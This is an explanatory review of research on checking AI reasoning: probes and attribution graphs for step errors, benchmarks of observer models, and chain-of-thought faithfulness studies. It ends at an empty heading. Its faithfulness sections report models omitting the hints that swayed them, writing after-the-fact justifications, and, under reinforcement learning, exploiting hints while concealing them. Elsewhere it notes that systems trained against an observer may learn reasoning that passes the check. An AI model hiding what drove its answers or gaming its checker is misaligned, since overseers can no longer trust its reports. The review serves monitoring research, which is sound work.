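Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Because the numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a substitute for each MLP, called a transcoder, to turn the same inputs into nearly the same outputs. A transcoder has 131,072 features, but only 128 can be active at once. A person can often work out what a single feature responds to, such as multiplication.

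The checking then has four stages:

1. Run the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs.
2. At the last token of a step, trace backwards from the model's prediction to find which features and input tokens influenced it, and how strongly. The result is a graph with features and tokens as nodes and influences as edges.
3. Keep the nodes and edges that account for most of the influence, about 80%, and summarise the graph as a list of numbers. These include how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, how densely they connect, and how short the path is from the problem to the prediction.
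4. Give the list to a classifier trained on labelled steps.

The tests used Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions, and grade-school word problems. The measure is AUROC, the chance, as a percentage, that a random faulty step gets a higher error score than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50. The table's rows show what the classifier trained on, and the columns show what it checked.

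| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | Grade-school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Grade-school | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best rival method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The method beat all the other methods when it was trained on the task it was checking, but it transferred badly to other tasks. It did worse than guessing when it was trained on word problems and tested on Boolean expressions, and vice versa. Training on all three tasks mostly fixed this, although the Boolean score stayed ten points below the score of the version trained only on that task.

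Even with a score of 92.5, the classifier would have to flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps to catch 95% of the faulty ones. Only 1.2% of the steps were faulty, so about one flag in 33 would be correct. On word problems, it would have to flag 80% of the correct steps.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with measures of the model's confidence and with simpler uses of its activations, but not with a process reward model or a generative verifier. Their results therefore don't show that the graph is better than the text for finding errors. A program can check the arithmetic exactly, and Zhao and colleagues used one to help label the steps.

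The competing methods included two simple probes, which scored between 53 and 56 on all three tasks. This seems to conflict with ReProbe's results. Zhao and colleagues' probes used the average activation from a single layer, whereas ReProbe used every layer and kept the tokens separate until a late stage. A simpler classifier can't fully explain the difference, because a linear version of ReProbe lost only 3.6 points on grade-school problems. The word-problem data also contained fewer than 600 faulty steps, which is not many to learn from. Because the two papers used different models and labels, we can't tell from them which difference matters.

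### Did changing a feature correct an error?

Zhao and colleagues report two cases in which changing a model's internal activations led it to correct a bad step. In one, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. They set the feature to zero and let the model write the step again. It wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147.

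In the other case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9). It reached 41, then subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. This time the researchers made a multiplication feature more active, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 to get −41.

These cases are better evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the step. But there are only two of them, with no success rate over many errors, and Zhao and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. The multiplication feature was too active in one case and not active enough in the other, so its activity alone didn't show that anything was wrong. The researchers had to know the correct next step before they could decide whether to increase or decrease the feature's activity.

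### What do activations add to the text?

The clearest advantage of a probe is speed, because the model has already computed the activations it uses. Ni and colleagues' probe took 13 to 14 seconds to score 500 competition solutions, compared with 34 seconds for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, not counting the time to write the solutions. Zhao and colleagues, however, describe circuit-based checking as requiring orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives, and they intend it for research.

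Activations may also contain signs of trouble that aren't visible in the text. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph before the model wrote a step, it predicted errors in word problems as well as the graph built afterwards, with an AUROC of 70.3 against 70.2. For arithmetic, the earlier graph did worse but still had an AUROC of 86. An observer that reads only the text can't judge a step before it is written. However, a classifier using the earlier graph is predicting that the model is likely to go wrong, perhaps because the problem is hard, rather than checking whether the step follows from the previous ones.

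Ni and colleagues similarly interpret their probe as measuring the model's confidence. If they are right, the probe should detect errors best when the model is unsure and worst when the model is confidently mistaken. For example, suppose a model has learned to read "invoices above $500 need a signature" as "only invoices above $500 need a signature". Its activations on the faulty invoice step might look just like those on a valid step. A separate observer that reads the text could still catch the mistake if it doesn't share the misconception.

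Using activations also requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who receives only text doesn't have. Each model needs its own probe, trained on labelled steps from that model. Training one took about four GPU-hours. Ni and colleagues put the cost of labels at about $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another. Either amount is modest for a widely used model. But the labels come from people, programs or other models that judged only the text, so the probe inherits their mistakes. For the same reason, a good score doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful.

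A probe's score doesn't explain what is wrong with a step, so a reader who sees a 0.9 probability of a fault has to check the step from scratch. A generative verifier can produce a written objection, such as that no rule exempts smaller invoices, which the reader can check against the rule. A graph of features gives more information than a score, but "multiplication was unusually active" is only evidence about the model's computation, and someone still has to work out whether the step follows.

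## How accurate are observers, and which errors do they miss?

The best observers catch most of the faulty steps in difficult mathematics, but many others miss nearly all of them. Observers are most likely to miss an error when a strong system made it, when the error is a missing premise, or when they already believe the answer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from observers that read text, not from probes.

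### Olympiad solutions by frontier models

*Hard2Verify*, which Pandit and colleagues published in October 2025, is one of the hardest tests of observers. They took 80 recent problems from ten olympiad-level competitions, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt them, and kept 200 solutions. Over three quarters of these answer open-ended questions, so an observer can't do well by remembering a final answer. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps and judged 58% of them correct. Few solutions were correct throughout, including only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72.

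The researchers tested 23 prompted language models and six process reward models as observers. The table gives the Balanced F1 of seven of these 29 observers on the three tasks.

| Observer | Each step | Whole trace | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open model) | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
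| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Some of these observers scored much higher on older tests. On the first-error task in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0. Hard2Verify has both harder problems and stronger solvers, so the comparison can't show how much each affected the scores. Hard2Verify also describes the process reward models as worse than random guessing at finding the first error, but it assumes a guesser that is right half the time. An observer that picked a step at random from a nine-step trace would be right far less often.

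The weak observers fail because they accept nearly every step. The reported scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of correct steps but flagged only 14% of faulty ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97% and flagged 44%. The weakest observers flag almost no faulty steps, and the ranking of observers roughly matches how well the models solve hard problems themselves.

Pandit and colleagues examined the mistakes of one mid-ranking observer, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. It accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equality held in general after proving it only at a single point. It also accepted a step in which Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. In both solutions, what the solver wrote looked fine, but part of the proof was missing.

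Observers score higher when they reason more before giving a verdict. The step score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest, and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Running the smaller model up to 16 times at the lowest setting and taking a majority vote barely improved its score, probably because the runs tended to miss the same errors.

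### Long chains of thought and newer observers

Raw chains of thought are longer than the tidy proofs in Hard2Verify, which have about nine steps, and they are full of false starts. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a test set of 1,236 such chains, averaging about 4,400 tokens, written by early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Because single lines were often too small to judge, the researchers grouped them into sections that each handle one subtask, about 16 per chain, and graduates in the relevant subjects labelled every section.

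The best observer, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its standard F1, averaged over traces, was 40.8, which isn't comparable with the Balanced F1 scores above. The best process reward model scored 29.2. That may understate how well its scores can identify faulty sections, because the researchers flagged a section only if it scored more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. The lowest-scoring section in each trace was faulty in 49% of traces.

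A model's skill at finding the first error in a short solution seems to be a poor predictor of its skill at finding every faulty section of a long one. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini was the best observer by a wide margin on ProcessBench, which tests the first skill, with an average Balanced F1 of 87.9. On DeltaBench, which tests the second, it was among the worst prompted models, with an F1 of 19.9.

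These observers are all old now, but Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested some newer ones on physics. They chose 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer all of them in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 107 contained a false step. Eight observers then read each solution without seeing the correct answer. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

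| Observer | Faulty traces flagged | Correct traces accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 54% | 59 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 56 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 90% | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 38% | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 74% | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 8% | 14 |

Claude Fable 5 raised few false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the faulty traces. Kimi K3's result probably understates its ability, because the researchers ran it with little reasoning to save money.

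Here some weak observers flagged too many traces rather than accepting everything. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly every trace, and Llama-3.3-70B, which accepted almost every step in Hard2Verify, flagged 46% of the correct traces. This may be partly due to the prompt, since an instruction to locate the first erroneous step implies that there is one. An observer that can't tell good steps from bad may follow whatever the prompt implies.

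Observers found it much harder to locate an error than to detect that a trace contained one. On average, the eight observers named the right step in only 26% of the faulty traces. Problems with the labels explain some of this. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label most of the traces and, separately, had two language models debate the labels for all of them. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79% of the time, and when both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements. The labels also follow a different rule from Hard2Verify's. They count false statements as errors but not missing justifications, so an observer that objected to missing justifications would have raised false alarms.

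### How do the problem, the solver and the observer affect accuracy?

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated problem difficulty from solver strength, which occur together in Hard2Verify. It used 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, as both solvers and observers on 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. An observer read each solution and accepted or rejected it. The verdict counted as right if the observer accepted a solution with a correct final answer or rejected one with a wrong final answer.

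As problems got harder, observers more often rejected solutions with the right answer (false alarms), but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no steady trend. The observers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they can reject a right answer when their own is wrong. On hard problems, 39% of the false alarms contained a mistake in the observer's own solution.

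Some of these rejections may have been justified. Zheng and colleagues found that correct answers to harder problems more often rest on a faulty step, and an observer that rejected such a solution for its reasoning would have been marked wrong here. The trend is therefore clearer evidence about how well observers judge answers than about how well they judge steps.

ProcessBench tests the checking of steps directly, and every kind of observer scored lower on harder problems. Between grade-school problems and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, Balanced F1 for finding the first error fell from 93 to 82 for o1-mini, from 79 to 54 for GPT-4o, and from 71 to 21 for the process reward model Skywork-PRM-7B. A process reward model that the researchers trained on PRM800K's human labels fell less than Skywork's, from 68 to 44. The researchers suspect that labels from sampled continuations are part of the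 reason the other process reward models did poorly.

**The solver's strength** mainly affected how often errors were missed. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers only on problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once, to control for the possibility that strong solvers fail on harder problems. They found that weak solvers often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while strong solvers tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

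Hard2Verify found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. An observer's score on older systems' reasoning will therefore tend to overstate how well it would check a newer, stronger system. Training a system against its observer can make the observer even less reliable, because the system may learn to write unsound reasoning that passes the check.

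Stronger observers were more accurate overall, but not on every kind of problem. On problems of medium difficulty, observers' accuracy in judging solutions rose almost linearly with their own success at solving problems. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. On hard problems in ordinary language, stronger observers did no better than weak ones, and all of them tended to do worse than a coin flip.

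That ceiling may apply only to the models tested, which were GPT-4o and open models with at most 72 billion parameters. The results for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that much stronger models can exceed it, at least in physics.

An observer might not need to be as strong as the solver if checking is easier than solving. Pandit and colleagues offer some evidence for this. When the three solvers checked their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, this is a low bar, because an observer could match the share written correctly just by accepting every step.

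### Missing premises and stated contradictions

An observer can find a false equation by looking at it, but to find a missing premise it has to work out what should have been there. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by creating both kinds of error in the same set of arguments.

Researchers took 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and had a model write a sound explanation of whether the behaviour in each was acceptable. They then edited most of the explanations to contain one of three errors: an omission (a missing premise or inference), a contradiction (two statements that conflict), or a hallucination (a detail that isn't in the image or text). Eight hundred people each read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models that can read images did the same task.

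| Explanation | People who reported an error | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of their apparent successes with omissions were probably guesses.

Repeating the check helped little. When the researchers ran a model five times on each of a smaller set of explanations, it identified contradictions in every run and hallucinations in 96% of runs, but omissions in only 28%. For 58% of the omissions, all five runs missed the error. Rejecting a trace if any run flags an error would therefore miss most omissions.

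Changing the prompt helped more. A general question about errors caught 31% of omissions, while a prompt listing the possible types of error caught 79%, and both flagged 20% of the sound explanations. Asking specifically about omissions caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues describe the prompt used for the table's ranges as general in one place and as the list of error types in another, so it's unclear how much a better prompt would improve those figures.

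Omissions are also common. GPT-5.2 found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the six models' unedited explanations, depending on the model, and two people who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with its judgements. But how much an explanation can leave out is partly a matter of convention. For example, a reader who fills in the obvious premise that hitting people hurts them may not regard its absence as an error. Some of the missed omissions may be harmless in this way.

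Observers show a similar split in mathematics. On DeltaBench, most were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors, where the solver takes a wrong approach. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. A solution with a bad strategy, like one with an omission, may contain no false line.

### Does the observer judge the argument or the answer?

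An observer given the right answer can flag a trace without reading its argument. Benchmarks often supply the answer, so Yeadon and colleagues tested its effect. They gave the observers the same physics traces again, with the correct answer and a warning that a trace can reach that answer through a false step.

When observers were given the correct answer, the average of their two scores, the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of correct traces accepted, rose from 64% to 80%. They accepted 76% of the correct traces instead of 66%, and flagged more of the faulty ones. A program that only compared final answers would have averaged 89%, but it would have missed every false step that led to a right answer. All of the observers' improvement on faulty traces came from the 83 with a wrong answer, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 with a right answer and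 a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points. That fall could easily be chance with so few traces, and in 22 of the 24 the error did not seriously undermine the argument. Still, there is no sign that knowing the answer helped observers check the reasoning.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it used the same traces and changed only the answer that the prompt described as correct. It tested seven of the observers.

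- For 82 traces with a wrong answer, the researchers presented that same wrong answer as the correct one. The share flagged was 66 points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no answer at all.
- For 50 traces with no errors, they presented a wrong answer from another solver's trace as correct. The share flagged rose by 58 points.

Confirming a wrong answer in the prompt misled strong observers too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the traces in the first group when no answer was supplied, but only 19% with the false confirmation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%. Observers had found the exact first error on their own in 177 cases, and in 98 of these they accepted the trace once the prompt confirmed the wrong answer.

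The second group shows that an observer may also invent an error to explain a conclusion it judges wrong. In 83% of the new false alarms, the observer flagged a step in the middle of the argument where the labels marked no error. A reader would have to check such an objection before trusting it.

An observer can reasonably trust an answer that it has been told is correct, but the resulting score then mixes two skills, and the observer can use only one of them when nobody knows the answer. In practice, an observer might also mislead itself by trusting its own answer. The observers in Zhou and colleagues' experiments often solved the problem before judging the solution. If an observer makes the same mistake as the solver, the matching answers may make it more likely to accept the solution. Yeadon and colleagues did not test this.

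People seem to have the same weakness. In Park and colleagues' study, those who agreed more with a moral verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning behind it. The correlation was modest (−0.29), and the cause could be in either direction, since noticing an error gives people a reason to disagree.

### How do false alarms add up over a long trace?

Even an observer that rarely objects to a valid step can reject most long traces. If it wrongly flags each valid step with probability p, and its errors are independent, it flags a fully valid trace of n steps with probability

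1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a trace of 154 steps and a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁴, or about 79%.

| False alarms per valid step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 154 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |

To flag fewer than 5% of valid 154-step traces, the observer needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.03% per step, or one in 3,000 valid steps. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to check about 9,000 valid steps without a false alarm. Hard2Verify has only 1,080 correct steps, so it is too small for this test.

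In one version of Yeadon and colleagues' physics test, the observer saw one step at a time, and any objection flagged the whole trace. Claude Fable 5 accepted 97% of the correct traces, while DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted only 18%. If the correct traces had about ten steps each, Claude Fable 5 raised a false alarm on roughly 0.3% of steps. At that rate, it would flag about 40% of correct traces with 154 steps.

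Real false alarms are not independent, however, which makes the problem smaller. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores imply that it flagged about 12% of the correct steps. If these errors were independent, it would have rejected about two thirds of fully correct nine-step solutions. Its scores on whole traces imply that it rejected at most 19%, so its false alarms must have clustered in a minority of the solutions. The 79% is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. It's hard to know how much clustering would help at 154 steps, because the longest trace in DeltaBench has only 53 sections.

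A second check of each flag can lower the false-alarm rate. If an observer has a 1% false-alarm rate and an independent check overturns 97% of its false alarms, the combined rate is 0.03%. The second check would also overturn some correct flags, so the combined system would miss more errors than the observer alone.

Observers may also miss more errors in long traces. He et al. found that prompted models did noticeably worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models were less accurate than prompted models on the shorter traces, but their accuracy stayed about the same at every length, perhaps because they score the sections in sequence instead of judging the whole trace at once.

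### Do these results carry over to law, medicine and planning?

None of these studies gives separate scores for legal arguments, diagnoses or plans. The nearest evidence suggests that observers are not much better at checking mathematics than other subjects. On DeltaBench, GPT-4-turbo had an F1 score of 38 for mathematics, 43 for programming, 46 for physics, chemistry and biology, and 42 for general reasoning. The problems and the number of errors differ between subjects, so small differences in these scores mean little.

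The broad patterns probably carry over too. Zhou and colleagues found the effects of difficulty and solver strength in all three of their domains, and omissions were hard to catch in both moral arguments and proofs.

Omissions may matter even more in medicine. Suppose a system writes, "The patient has a bacterial infection. Penicillin kills these bacteria. So the patient should take penicillin." Both premises may be true, but the argument omits whether the patient is allergic. An observer that looks only for false statements will accept it. Checking reasoning in medicine and law also requires more factual knowledge. In He and colleagues' analysis, mistaken knowledge made up 17% of the errors in physics, chemistry and biology, and an observer with the same gap in its knowledge would miss those errors.

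Plans vary more in how easily they can be checked. When the constraints are explicit, each step has a clear standard to meet. Ni and colleagues tested their probe on trip and meeting problems of this kind, and it did well. A plan for a company or a hospital depends on predictions about what people will do, and a step can be reasonable without being certain.

Measuring accuracy is the harder obstacle. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators reference solutions because even those with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Pandit and colleagues also gave their annotators official solutions. A disputed contract has no official solution, and two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a step in the reasoning needs further support. A developer who wants to use an observer in a field like law would need experts to label traces from that field,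 and would have to measure how often the experts agree before relying much on the observer's score.

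## Does valid stated reasoning show how the system reached its answer?

Valid stated reasoning doesn't show how the system reached its answer. If an argument is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion is true, whatever process produced the argument. That is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether to accept the conclusion. A reader who wants to know how the system reached it, perhaps to predict what the system will do next, also needs the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Checking the logic can't establish that.

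### A proof and a purchase

With a mathematical proof, faithfulness hardly matters. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, give an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive integer n for which

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive integers. The model tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints", concluded that there are no solutions for any n ≥ 2, and answered n = 1. The answer is right, but the trace contains no such examination. An observer should reject the step because one failed attempt proves nothing about the other cases, and it can do so without knowing where the answer came from. If the model had written a sound argument for every n ≥ 2, a reader could accept the result even if the model had guessed it first.

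Suppose a company lets an AI system order office supplies but requires it to use the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday. The system orders paper from Northway and explains, "Northway charges $410 and Eastfield charges $450. Both can deliver by Friday, so under the rule the order goes to Northway." If the prices and dates are right, the company can accept the order.

But the system may have picked Northway because it came first in the list, and worked out the justification afterwards. Next month, when Eastfield is cheaper, it might order from Northway again and cite doubts about Eastfield's delivery date. A manager deciding whether to stop approving each order needs to know which process the system is using, and this month both processes produce the same explanation. The manager could find out by reversing the list, or swapping the prices, and seeing whether the system still picks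 Northway. Most studies of faithfulness use some version of this experiment.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the best-known tests of this in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as somebody's opinion or an apparent answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a thorough explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

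Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, the newest from early 2026, on 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models then judged the traces with no match.

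| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

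A trace might include the professor's opinion and a statement that the model will solve the problem independently, then end with the professor's answer. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 might not. The mention is a useful warning for an observer checking for undue influence, but it isn't enough to show why the model gave that answer.

The definition also helps explain why Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8% and the Anthropic study's was 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies. Some of the apparent unfaithfulness could be noise. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only about 11% of answers, and if any small edit to the prompt would have changed some of those, then leaving the hint out of the reasoning in those cases wasn't unfaithful.

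Which text the observer reads also matters. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A company that reads only the explanation its purchasing system gives with an order may therefore miss what the system wrote while deciding.

A model's use of helpful hints may be harder to detect than its use of misleading ones. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a helpful hint leads a model to the right answer, the model can then write a valid argument for that answer, and an observer that checks only validity would have nothing to flag.

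### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers. For example, one question might be whether film A came out later than film B, and the other whether film B came out later than film A. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

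In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, often on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. The correct answer to the reversed question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its stated reasoning was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering no and produced arguments to fit.

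The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if three conditions held:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. All four models are now old. Earlier versions of the test gave rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, but the rates fell when the researchers removed more ambiguous questions.

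Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks very unfaithful in the Anthropic study and almost perfectly faithful in this one. The results are compatible because the Anthropic study counted only cases where a hint had already changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues calculated their rate over all pairs, including the many where nothing biased the model towards a wrong answer. Their test also can't detect a hidden reason that never produces a contradiction. In the purchasing example, the system would pass as long as Northway happened to be cheaper.

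A contradiction doesn't always mean the reasoning was unfaithful. A different wording may lead the model to recall a different release date and then reason faithfully from the wrong one. In the median model, about half of the pairs classed as unfaithful involved changed facts with no change of argument, which fits that explanation. Another 18% involved a change of argument with the same facts, which is harder to explain that way. The researchers found that probes could partly predict the model's leaning before the reasoning began.

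Both studies look for justifications written after the fact. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways a trace can be unfaithful. First, a model may need to write the text to compute its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by altering the trace and checking whether performance falls as expected. Second, the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers test for this by paraphrasing the trace. No single test detects all three kinds of unfaithfulness.

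There is less evidence on the newest closed models, and most of it comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic's recent system cards (documents describing a model's safety tests) consistently report some unfaithful thinking, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, suggests that the model's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Neither company publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and Google DeepMind's safety framework reports do not systematically include any.

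### Reasoning consistency scanning

All of these experiments require running the model again under changed conditions, which someone with only a saved transcript can't do. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) therefore asks the easier question of whether the stated reasoning agrees with the answer. The scanner, a language model, reads the question, reasoning and answer, then checks for six kinds of inconsistency in a fixed order, stopping at the first that fits. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column gives the share of each kind that the scanner identified correctly in Santano's benchmark.

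| Kind | Example from the purchasing system | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | It only restates that it must choose a supplier. | 80% |
| Contradictory reasoning | It argues that price must decide, and also that price must not matter. | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | It wanders between prices and dates and reaches no conclusion. | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | It concludes that Eastfield is better, then orders from Northway. | 75% |
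| Reasoning abandonment | It notes that Northway often delivers late, and the answer ignores this. | 62% |
| Perfunctory reasoning | It writes "Northway seems fine", then gives a detailed plan for the year's orders. | 83% |

The benchmark has 60 transcripts from a safety test for behaviours such as self-preservation and deception. Santano left the consistent examples as DeepSeek V4 Pro had written them and edited others to introduce a particular fault. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the scanner had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71, and it recognised all 15 consistent transcripts. Santano revised the scanner repeatedly and chose the judge by its performance on this benchmark, so its accuracy on new transcripts may well be lower. The figures for each kind of fault come from a handful of examples.

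Santano then applied the scanner to three safety evaluations. One poses moral dilemmas, and another uses multiple-choice questions to test what a model knows about itself and its situation. The third tests whether an agent will act harmfully inside a company. It supplied only one transcript per model, and the scanner flagged none of these. The results cover three models because a fourth, GPT-5.4, returned no visible reasoning.

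On the moral dilemmas, the scanner flagged about 1% of transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% of those from gpt-oss-120b. Rates were mostly higher on the multiple-choice questions, reaching 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions about influence and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about stages of training. Most flags were for absent or perfunctory reasoning. Santano suggests that some models treat reasoning as a formality when they only have to output a letter.

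But the way a provider exposes reasoning may explain much of this. Gemini's interface returned summaries, which look less detailed than full reasoning. In one flagged case, the summary ended with "evaluation" as the favoured answer, but the model answered "pretraining". The full reasoning might have changed course again after that point. One of the cases flagged as absent reasoning, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, had no reasoning text at all, which may only mean the model answered an easy question directly.

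Some flags are also debatable. When gpt-oss-120b was asked whether to speed up drilling that might kill organisms, it first reasoned that it could offer general advice, but ended with a plan for "a brief refusal" and then refused. The scanner flagged this as abandonment because the answer contained no advice, although the refusal matched the final plan.

A scan can show, without an experiment, that a transcript is poor evidence of how the model decided. If the reasoning favours Eastfield but the order goes to Northway, the text leaves out something that mattered. A pass shows much less because, as Santano acknowledges, consistent reasoning may be entirely after the fact. This would be the case if the purchasing system chose the first name on the list. Consistent reasoning can also be invalid, as in "The invoice is below $500, so it needs no signature", which agrees with the answer "no signature".

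### How well can observers monitor current models?

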